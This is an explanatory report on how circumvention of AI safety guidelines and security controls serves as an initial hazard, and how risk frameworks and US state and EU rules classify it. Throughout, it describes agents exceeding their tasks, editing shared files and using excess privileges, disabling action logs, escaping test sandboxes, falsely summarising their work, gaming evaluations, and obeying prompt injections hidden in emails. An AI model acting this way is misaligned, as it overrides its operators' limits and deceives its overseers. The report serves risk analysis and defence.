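# Circumvented safety guidelines and bypassed security controls as initial hazards of AI systems

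## What does it mean to call circumvention an initial hazard?

Companies that build or use AI systems limit them with safety guidelines and security controls, together called safeguards. Safety guidelines are rules that companies train or instruct a model to follow, such as refusing requests for help with a weapon. Security controls are barriers around the model that should hold whether or not it follows those rules, such as an account that cannot open the payroll. Circumvention means reaching an outcome that somebody put a safeguard in place to prevent, by any route and with any intent. A user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal has circumvented a guideline. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) has circumvented a control if it gets out of the isolated computer on which its developers were testing it.

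Neither case necessarily hurts anyone. The chatbot's answer may be useless, and the developers may catch the agent within the hour. Analysts of AI risk therefore treat circumvention as an early step on a path that can end in harm, and they describe such paths in terms borrowed from older safety fields.

### From hazard to consequence

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the basic terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A hazard is "a potential source of harm", an event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a consequence is the outcome of an event, measured against somebody's objectives. A tank of chlorine is a hazard, its valve bursting is an event, and the neighbours' injuries are the consequence. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance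 of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. For Khlaaf, an assessor determines a risk by asking how probable and how severe a hazard's effects would be.

Chin then maps a path "from the initial hazard to the resulting harms" for each of six catastrophic risks. Reduced to their main links, the paths run like this:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
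|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Model with capabilities in these fields | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure, supply chains and international relations |
| Sudden loss of control | AI with superintelligent capabilities | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
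| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Destabilised relations between states | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

Four of the six paths begin with a model capability. Chin gives two reasons for starting with capabilities. First, they are dual-use, so they may or may not lead to harm. A model that could help design a pathogen could also serve medical research. Second, developers already assess capabilities, much as safety engineers analyse hazards. Chin also grants that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective, and the last two rows are examples. Emissions accumulate without a single identifiable event, and when international tensions are high, nearly any event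 could start a war.

On Chin's map, circumvention would be a step between the first link and the second. It does not appear in the hazard column. If the developers of a biologically capable model have trained it to refuse, for example, a would-be poisoner has to get past the refusal before the model is any help. Calling circumvention the *initial* hazard means starting the analysis at that step, without claiming that it came first in time.

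The 2022 edition of ISO's risk vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), allows this by stating that "An event can be a risk source". Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory's test environment and reaches another company's servers. The laboratory would be correct to treat the escape as an event whose sources were a capable model and a badly drawn network rule, and the other company would be correct to treat it as the source of a later event, which is whatever the agent does on its servers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that the categories tend to get mixed in practice, since most techniques for finding risks turn up sources, events and consequences together.

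The best reason to start at circumvention, and not at the capability behind it, is that circumvention makes later harm more likely and more severe. This reason comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The review describes "precursor" pathways, which degrade the defences that would otherwise intervene. For example, an agent that switches off the log of its own actions hasn't hurt anyone by doing so, but whatever it does next is more dangerous.

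This choice has a drawback, though, because an analyst who looks only for broken limits will miss hazards that arise when none are broken. The same reviewers warn that mundane unreliability could also cause severe harm. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, add that a system as a whole may drift into a hazardous state even when every AI in it is working exactly as its developers trained it. An agent that pays a forged bill has circumvented nothing if it had permission to pay bills and no rule against paying this one.

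### What different analysts call the hazard

Writers use "hazard" to mean quite different things, so they could disagree about which part of the following invented case is the hazard. A firm lets an AI agent manage its bookkeeping and tells it never to delete invoices. The firm also meant to block the agent's user account from deleting them, but an administrator copied the settings from a clerk's account, which allowed deletion. One evening the agent deletes what look like duplicates, a month of invoices disappears, and the firm cannot bill its customers.

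Going by most of the six pathways, Chin would identify the agent's ability to operate accounting software as the hazard. Systems-theoretic analysts look for danger in the interactions between parts, so they would point to the whole arrangement. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), a study of coding agents inside AI companies, lists as one such state a set of safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. That description fitted the firm's accounts department rather well even before anything vanished.

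The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, treats a hazard as an occurrence or circumstance. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI hazard "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and an incident involves actual harm. The deletion of the firm's invoices is a hazard if the firm restores them from a backup in time, and an incident if it loses the money. The OECD also runs a public monitor that sorts news reports by this test and provides software-generated explanations. One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, covers a security company's warning about poorly governed agents, and the monitor labels it a "hazard" because the warning reported no actual harm. The summary of another entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), says that escapes from test environments caused cybersecurity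 harm. Under the OECD's definitions, those escapes would be more than hazards if the harm was of a listed kind.

Singapore's Agentic Risk & Capability framework uses "hazard" for the outcome at the end of the chain. A hazard "describes the resulting impact" (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*), so the loss of the invoices would itself be the hazard. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, use the word for a condition they plant in an agent's surroundings, such as an email from a third party who wants something the user did not ask for.

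The disagreement extends to much more serious cases, such as loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Barrett and colleagues report that at least one researcher counts loss of control as a harm in itself, though the more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, leaves open whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars.

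This report keeps the ISO sense of hazard, a potential source of harm. The initial hazard is the one from which an analyst starts tracing a path to harm, and a hazardous event is one in which a hazard begins to have consequences. Circumvention is itself an event, but it fits this usage because it leaves behind a system that its operators believe is limited but that is no longer limited in some respect.

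### Guidelines and controls

A guideline works only if the model acts on it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why a guideline shouldn't be treated as a barrier. A language model takes in its prompt as a single run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The firm's rule about invoices and the body of a supplier's email are both part of that text, and nothing inherent in the model separates instructions from content the model is only meant to read. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which an attacker's data could execute as a command. Programmers fixed it with queries that force the database to treat certain inputs as data, whatever they contain. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions,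 but this reduces the risk without eliminating it, so David C urges designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

A missing delete permission is a safeguard of that kind. The accounting software checks the account's rights and refuses, regardless of what the model has read or concluded. Controls can also fail, because people misconfigure them or the software has flaws. ISO's vocabulary includes a warning that controls do not always have the effect people assume, and Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on how well controls work for the most advanced AI severely limited. Some safeguards are hard to classify. A second model that screens the first one's actions counts as a control because it works without the first model's cooperation, but it still makes the kinds of mistakes that models make.

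(The names can mislead. For Khlaaf, safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security means keeping the surroundings from harming the system. Taking away an agent's right to delete is a security engineer's tool put to a safety purpose.)

If the administrator in the invoice case had set up the account properly, the software would have blocked the deletion even though the agent ignored its guideline. The firm would still have its invoices, along with a log entry that gave it reason to worry about its agent. The control can also fail alone, when the settings are wrong but the agent follows its instruction. Every invoice is then still in place, but the firm may not know that one sentence of instruction is all that protects them. This silent failure is more dangerous because it gives the firm no reason to investigate. The invoices are deleted only when both safeguards fail.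 The initial hazard is then an agent that disregards its instruction while holding an account that can delete, the hazardous event is the deletion, and the consequence is that customers go unbilled.

Lia and Dipta built a simulation in which guidelines are nearly the only safeguard. Their agents can reach all nine of its apps, and only the user's request indicates which ones they should change. Nothing in the simulation blocks changes to the other apps, so these usually succeed. The grading software flags any attempt to change an app outside the task, so a broken guideline counts even where a barrier would have stopped the change.

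How likely the guideline is to fail, and how much the failure can do, also depends on the system's capabilities, propensities, affordances and privileges. A capability is something the system is able to do, such as the office agent's ability to work out how to operate a delete function. A propensity is how inclined the system is to use a capability in a given situation, such as how readily the agent deletes records when somebody has asked for a tidy ledger. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's environment, such as the delete function in the accounting software. A privilege, or permission, is an authorisation to act, such as the right of the agent's account to use that function. The model's developer largely shapes capabilities and propensities, while the firm mainly controls the software it connects and the rights it grants. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers'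 safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and attend less systematically to affordances and the setting in which people use the model, which is where the administrator made the mistake.

### Three origins

The deletion could have started in three ways. An employee hiding a fraud might have pressed the agent until it complied. This would be misuse by a user, and an input that gets a model to break its guidelines is called a jailbreak. A supplier might have hidden an instruction in an email that the agent read, which is prompt injection, a form of manipulation by an outsider. Or the agent might have deleted the invoices without being asked, by error or by choice. A correctly configured account would have prevented the deletion in all three cases, but almost all other prevention depends on the cause. A firm can vet and discipline its employees, but not everyone who emails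 it, and searching for a culprit is wasted effort if the agent acted on its own. Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor.

David C describes manipulation from outside with an old term from computer security, the "confused deputy", in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with lower ones. The supplier has no account in the firm's books but in effect uses the agent's.

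The outsider need not be hostile, either. In one of Lia and Dipta's scenarios, a user has chosen a new password, and a contact named Michael emails to recommend a different one because the user's is too short. Michael is a real contact with a plausible reason, but he has no authority to change the task. When messages like this were the only disturbance, the strongest of the 16 models tested failed 55% of the tasks they had completed without any disturbance. The hazard that most affected the weaker models involved no other person. An operation failed with an error message that did not make clear whether the change had gone through, and these models then failed 34% of the tasks they had completed undisturbed. An agent that retries after such an error may make a payment twice. With all four planted hazards present, the average pass rate across all the models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

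"Error or choice" covers two cases that Chin distinguishes, a model failing at something people want and a model succeeding at something they do not want. An agent that mistakes real invoices for duplicates is an example of the first, and one that deletes invoices to cover up an earlier mistake is an example of the second. A more capable model should fail less often, but it could be better at doing things people do not want.

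It can be hard to tell afterwards which hazard caused a failure. Lia and Dipta run each task several times, with no hazards, with each hazard alone, and with all of them together. They attribute a failure in the combined run to one hazard only if that hazard, and no other, reproduces it alone. If no single hazard reproduces the failure, they record an interaction between hazards. The firm with the missing invoices cannot rerun the evening and has to rely on its log, which may also be missing if the agent's account had permission to delete it.

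## How do risk frameworks and laws classify it?

In a hypothetical case, a company that trains AI models uses one as a coding agent on its own computers. An engineer asks the agent to repair one program and leave everything else alone. The agent traces the fault to a settings file that dozens of programs share. Its account has permission to edit that file, so the agent edits it. The program runs again, nothing else breaks, and a colleague notices the change the next morning and reverses it.

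The agent broke a guideline and went beyond its task, but it harmed nobody. People who classify AI risks would still disagree about how to categorize the edit. Depending on the scheme, they might consider who acted, whether the act was deliberate, what made it possible, or what damage it did. The category they choose affects which company team investigates and whether any public authority hears about the edit.

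### Catalogues of risk

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes it as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The researchers classify these risks by cause and by effect. The classification by cause covers whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the act is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The classification by effect has seven domains, including discrimination, privacy violations and misinformation.

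The entry "Adversarial AI: Circumvention of Technical Security Measures" comes from Gabriel and colleagues (2024), who studied advanced AI assistants. PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI* reproduces it together with MIT's coding. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the measures companies take against misuse become "a new target for attack". An attacker exploits a weakness in a model, either to make it misbehave or to gain unauthorised access to it. In 2024 this took some skill at writing prompts, and developers often patched the weaknesses. Gabriel and colleagues thought that attackers might later train AI agents to find new weaknesses, while developers raced to build better filters. They considered the damage somewhat limited as long as assistants were mainly text chatbots, and expected it to grow once assistants could take actions with higher stakes. The coding agent in the invented case can take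 such actions.

MIT's coders filed this entry under privacy and security, in a subdomain for vulnerabilities and attacks. They marked the risk as intentional and arising after deployment. They listed the responsible party as "other" rather than "human" or "AI", presumably because the text mentions both human attackers and the AI agents they might train. The entry's text and coding describe an attack, though its title seems broad enough to also cover an agent that gets around a control unprompted.

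*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of behaviour through which a model serves its own objectives, which may differ from what its users intend. "Control Measure Subversion" is one of its seven categories. The others are reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified objective), deception, evaluation gaming (manipulating performance in safety tests), strategic research sabotage, influence operations and successor system manipulation. A user's jailbreak doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because it serves the user's objectives rather than the model's.

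A strategic act and an honest mistake may look the same from outside, so it can be difficult to tell whether a model was serving an objective of its own. Kumarage and colleagues therefore wrote more than 1,000 test scenarios with two checklists each, one for the model's visible response and one for its written reasoning. They acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. They also divided the work of generating scenarios among several AI agents, each with only partial knowledge of the system, in case a central agent subverted the controls on it.

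Security practitioners are more interested in the weakness than in the motive. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Three of its entries bear directly on circumvention, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions of them:

| Entry | Definition, in brief | OWASP's example |
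|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes an agent's objectives or decisions | Hidden prompts turned AI assistants into "silent exfiltration engines", which leaked data |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent misuses a legitimate tool | An incident involving Amazon's assistant Q, in which legitimate tools produced destructive results |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent unintentionally reuses, escalates or leaks credentials or access it has inherited | Leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope |

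OWASP's announcement of the list presented these entries as showing how attackers can subvert agents, but the definitions also cover failures that involve no attacker. Tool misuse can result from "ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs", according to TechRepublic's summary, so it includes a user's careless wording and an administrator's mistake as well as an outsider's attack. An agent can also commit privilege abuse unintentionally. The tenth entry, rogue agents, is the closest to what Kumarage and colleagues study. It covers agents that depart from intended behaviour because they are "compromised or misaligned", according to *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped*, an article by the security vendor Astrix. The entry therefore includes both agents compromised by attackers and agents with goals their developers did not intend.

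These schemes are hard to compare partly because some of their categories name what goes wrong and others name how it happens. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) separates the two. It lists each risk once, along with the mechanisms through which it can occur, so that an auditor can test each mechanism separately. For example, a model might leak personal data by repeating details that somebody typed into the conversation or by reproducing details from its training data. The taxonomy gives the first mechanism its worst severity rating once the model leaks in 60% of trials, but gives the second that rating at 30%, because users have no way of knowing that the training data exposes them.

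The same approach would suit circumvention, with "agent acts outside its task" as the risk and hidden instructions, excessive permissions and the model's own strategy among its mechanisms. An auditor could then fail a company for granting excessive permissions without determining the agent's goal.

### Sources of risk in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, but the duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according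 to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chapter is about systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A "systemic risk source" is any factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or in combination with others. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that some other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same concept. It adds that a safeguard's own shortcomings can be a risk source. By that reasoning, a refusal that users can easily get past would itself be a hazard.

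The sources fall into three lists. The first covers 14 capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and the ability of a model to modify the environment in which it runs. The second covers propensities, including misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to having the model's goals changed, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same position. The third covers affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and poor infrastructure security.

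Circumvention therefore has no single place in the Code. To escape from a test environment, an agent needs some ability to get out, some inclination to do so (or someone who makes it), and a way out. The Code puts a model's vulnerability to the "adversarial removal of guardrails" in the last list, alongside its number of users. This is a little odd, since resistance to attack seems more like a property of the model than of its surroundings, but the list also has to include everything that fits neither of the others.

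Separating the lists is useful because each calls for different evidence. A developer can show that a model is able to evade oversight by asking it to try. To learn whether the model tends to do so, the developer has to observe what it does when nobody has asked it to. The developer can look up the model's access to tools in existing records. In the case of the settings file, testing the model's coding ability would have revealed little, but checking its account would have shown that it could edit the file.

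Signatories' evaluations must also consider how far safety measures "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so a signatory's security staff must guard against the company's own model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code requires providers to always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition depends on what people can still do about the model, so an agent that ignores an instruction but stops as soon as an engineer tells it to has not brought about a loss of control, although its developer might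 reasonably worry about future incidents.

### What developers have to report

California's legislature enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, which aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report every "critical safety incident". The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are practically identical. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

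- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

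The deception clause is the only part of the definition that requires no harm, so a developer may have to report a model that subverts its controls even if nobody gets hurt. Earlier versions of the California bill were broader, but legislators narrowed certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

The deception clause is still narrow because it covers only deception that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer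 or user. A developer that catches its model in a deception is the first to judge whether the episode meets this standard, and reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

The clause also requires that the model deceive its developer. If an agent switches off its monitoring and says so in its summary, it has subverted a control without deceiving anyone, and its developer would have nothing to report unless the episode led to injury or catastrophe. The same is true if the agent deceives a customer but not its developer. Neither legislature made the model's motive part of the test, so the clause would seem to apply even if hidden instructions from an outsider caused the agent to deceive its developer.

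The exception for tests covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer need not report a model that deceives its monitors in a test of whether it would. If the same model did so during an ordinary test of its coding skills, the exception would not apply, at least on a plain reading. The exception also does not extend to the other three items, so if a model injured someone by escaping during any kind of test, the loss-of-control item would still cover it.

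A good argument for the exception is that, without it, a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have more to report than one that didn't look. But deliberate tests are where a developer is most likely to catch this behaviour early. Kumarage and colleagues ran their scenarios on 11 models and detected risky behaviour at rates from 14.45% to 72.72%. Newer generations did much better, and the researchers suspect that models may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. If so, a clean record in designed tests is weaker evidence of safe behaviour, which makes incidents outside those tests more important.

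Some test findings may reach the authorities by another route. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover the danger that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. Even if no incident has occurred, they must also send summaries of their assessments of this internal use, normally every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

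The two states differ most on timing. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a New York developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. It therefore can't postpone its report by leaving an internal investigation open. In both states, a developer must disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so these deadlines don't help if the deception works.

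The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines according to the outcome. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of fundamental-rights law. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

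These definitions lead to different reporting duties when a model's weights are stolen. The Code counts the removal of weights from secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief or the model removes them, and gives the company five days to report it. In California and New York, the same theft counts under the weights item only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company operating in all three places could therefore have to report a theft to the EU but not to either state.

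The Code also requires a signatory's final report on a serious incident, due within 60 days of resolving it, to analyse the root cause and describe any "failures or circumventions" of the signatory's safeguards. The report must include relevant patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, the Code's incident-reporting commitment does not require a separate report for a near miss that no serious incident follows.

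### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a much broader view of loss of control in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apollo Research who compared definitions of loss of control, quote the bill's version in full. It covers any scenario in which an AI system does at least one of these things:

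- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm, so the plainer reading is that breaking a rule is enough, though a lawyer might argue that "otherwise" implies the other items require harm too. If breaking a rule is enough, a chatbot that answers in French after its operator has told it to use English is out of control. That is surely not what the Code is meant to cover, since the operator can still correct the chatbot or turn it off.

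The senators' definition serves a different purpose from the state laws, and that may justify some of its breadth. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would evaluate how likely such scenarios are, and an evaluator looking for early signs of trouble has reason to consider a wide range of events. But Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition, officials could "cry wolf" over events that fall well short of loss of control, and people might then dismiss the serious cases as speculation.

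### The edited settings file, scheme by scheme

Suppose the agent in the opening example lists its edit to the shared file in its summary. Now suppose it instead falsely reports that it changed only the program, and the engineers discover the edit from a separate log.

| Scheme | Agent discloses the edit | Agent conceals the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, classification by cause | AI responsible; intent unclear | AI responsible; probably intentional |
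| Kumarage and colleagues | Outside the taxonomy if it was a mistake | Deception; also control measure subversion if the aim was to escape oversight |
| OWASP | Tool misuse, through excessive permissions | Tool misuse, and possibly a rogue agent |
| EU Code | Risk sources present; no serious incident | Stronger evidence of a dangerous propensity; still no serious incident |
| California and New York | Not reportable | Reportable only if it subverted the developer's controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
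| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control | Loss of control |

For OWASP, the false summary changes little. The account had a permission it didn't need, and the company should remove that permission in either case. For Kumarage and colleagues, the summary could change the diagnosis from a model that misunderstood its task to one that misled its developer. In the two states, it could create a legal duty, although one false summary about a harmless edit would be weak evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives. The Senate bill's definition doesn't distinguish between the two versions, which is a serious weakness for anyone using it to decide which incidents deserve attention first.

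The same edit, allowed by the same permission, would be classified differently if it had a different cause. If an outsider had planted an instruction in the code that the agent was reading, MIT's coders could mark the edit as intentional and attribute it to a human, and OWASP would class it as agent goal hijack. Kumarage and colleagues would have less reason to include it, because the objective would have come from the outsider.

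If the agent had instead made the edit at a customer's office, the customer would have no duty to report it under either state's law, because the customer did not train the model. The customer could still tell the authorities, since both states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The developer's duty would be no wider than before, and the developer might never learn of the edit. Signatories to the EU Code have to make it easier for users and other companies to report serious incidents to them, but hardly anyone would report an edit that caused no damage. Galdon Clavell and colleagues observe that the major regulations predate the use of AI as agents. The customer's position illustrates the problem, because the company best placed to see the edit has no duty to report it.

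Each basis for classification has a practical drawback. Harm is relatively easy to recognise, but a scheme based on it misses circumvention that a company could learn from before any harm occurs. Intent separates worrying cases from clumsy ones, but investigators have to infer it from logs and from the system's stated reasoning, which may not reflect why it acted. The mechanism is usually the best guide to prevention, because a company can remove a permission or block a route without establishing harm or intent. However, it is a poor guide to urgency, since the same excessive permission could lead to a harmless edit or to the loss of a company's records.

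Legislators had reason to limit mandatory reports. If the Senate bill's definition triggered them, developers would have to report every agent that edited the wrong file, and the few important reports would be hard to find. But the narrower definitions leave the public with little information about harmless circumvention. Both states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws. They will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. This information will cover only critical safety incidents, so it is unlikely to include either version of the settings-file edit.

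## How do a system's privileges determine what a bypass can do?

Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to delete last month's invoices. A clerk pastes the email into a chatbot that has no tools and asks for a summary. If the chatbot follows the instruction, the most it can do is briefly confuse the clerk by falsely claiming that it deleted the invoices. Now suppose the bookkeeping agent from the earlier example reads the same email while using an administrator's account. If it follows the instruction, it deletes the invoices.

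The two models could be identical, and both made the same mistake of treating a stranger's text as an instruction. The difference is what the firm connected to the model and what it allowed the account to do. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), cites updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of changes an agent could get wrong. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and that lapses in managing them can turn a buggy agent's impact "from minor to catastrophic".

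Privileges matter less for chatbots, because some text is dangerous in itself. A model with no tools could still tell someone how to make a poison. But an agent does most of its damage by acting, and it can only act through the access it has.

### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose reducing the risk of loss of control by managing three things outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is a use case combined with its environment. A system that transliterates old documents for an army and one that helps the same army choose targets share an environment, but a malfunction in the second would be far more serious. Affordances and permissions, which the first section defined, work together. A system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish them, and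 permission to publish is useless if the system cannot reach the site.

Stix and colleagues would ideally start from capabilities and propensities, but researchers have not agreed on which ones could lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. For example, researchers disagree about whether an AI system would need to be able to copy itself to sustain itself outside human control. They also have no accepted way to account for several moderate capabilities adding up to a dangerous one. A firm does not need to settle any of this to decide that its agent may not delete invoices.

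Whoever deploys an AI system should judge whether the context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, they should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. They should then restrict permissions to the minimum and weigh the benefit of any extra permission against the loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

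The framework still depends partly on capabilities. Unlike a button that only prints a report, a tool that runs code makes a vast number of actions possible, and how many of those are realistic depends on the model. If the firm switches to a more capable model, the risk may rise even if the account's permissions stay the same. Stix and colleagues partly address this by recommending a new review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

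### Singapore's ARC framework

The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework from Khoo and colleagues is a procedure for organisations that have to review many agents. A team first describes its system in terms of three elements:

- components, which are the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory
- design, which covers how agents are connected, what roles and access each one has, and how people monitor them
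- capabilities, which are the actions the system can carry out on its own, such as running code, managing files or making business transactions.

Khoo and colleagues use "capability" more broadly than the rest of this report does, because they include access. By their definition, a model that could operate accounting software but isn't connected to any lacks that capability. They prefer to classify actions instead of tools because many tools do the same job, and a single tool can have many uses.

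The team then considers how each element could fail. The agent may perform badly or act against its users' aims, a malicious outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction. Every entry in the risk register has to name an element where the risk originates, one of these failure modes, and at least one resulting hazard, which in ARC means a harmful impact.

Khoo and colleagues give the example of Vibe Coder, a hypothetical agent that builds web apps for people who cannot program. The risk is "Overwriting or deleting database tables or files", which arises from the agent's capability to manage files and data. Agent failure or external manipulation could cause it, and it would affect data and applications. They rate the impact at 3 out of 5 because Vibe Coder only releases apps to a staging area for testing, never to real customers. They rate the likelihood at 4 because another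 coding agent has deleted a database before. The hypothetical company acts on any risk that scores at least 3 on both scales, so it has to apply controls to this one and then judge the residual risk.

In the draft register, 48 risks apply to Vibe Coder, and 25 of them pass the company's thresholds. A second hypothetical agent, which only searches the web and writes reports, has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass. Part of that gap comes from the second company's more lenient threshold for likelihood.

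For the bookkeeping agent, the register's existing entry on overly permissive roles fits well. The element is the design (specifically access controls), the failure mode is agent failure, and the impact is lost data. A firm that filled in this entry honestly would have had to look at the copied account settings, which is probably the framework's main benefit. The scores are much less reliable because they rest on the team's judgement, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

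### Excess, borrowed and combined privileges

The bookkeeping agent could delete invoices because its account allowed more than its task required. Excess privileges like these are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Most excess privileges go unused, so they cause no trouble and nobody removes them.

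Agents can also try to use more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, when a less powerful one would have been enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) classes such behaviour as an error even when the final result is correct. This is sensible, since a firm that checked only the results would miss the problem.

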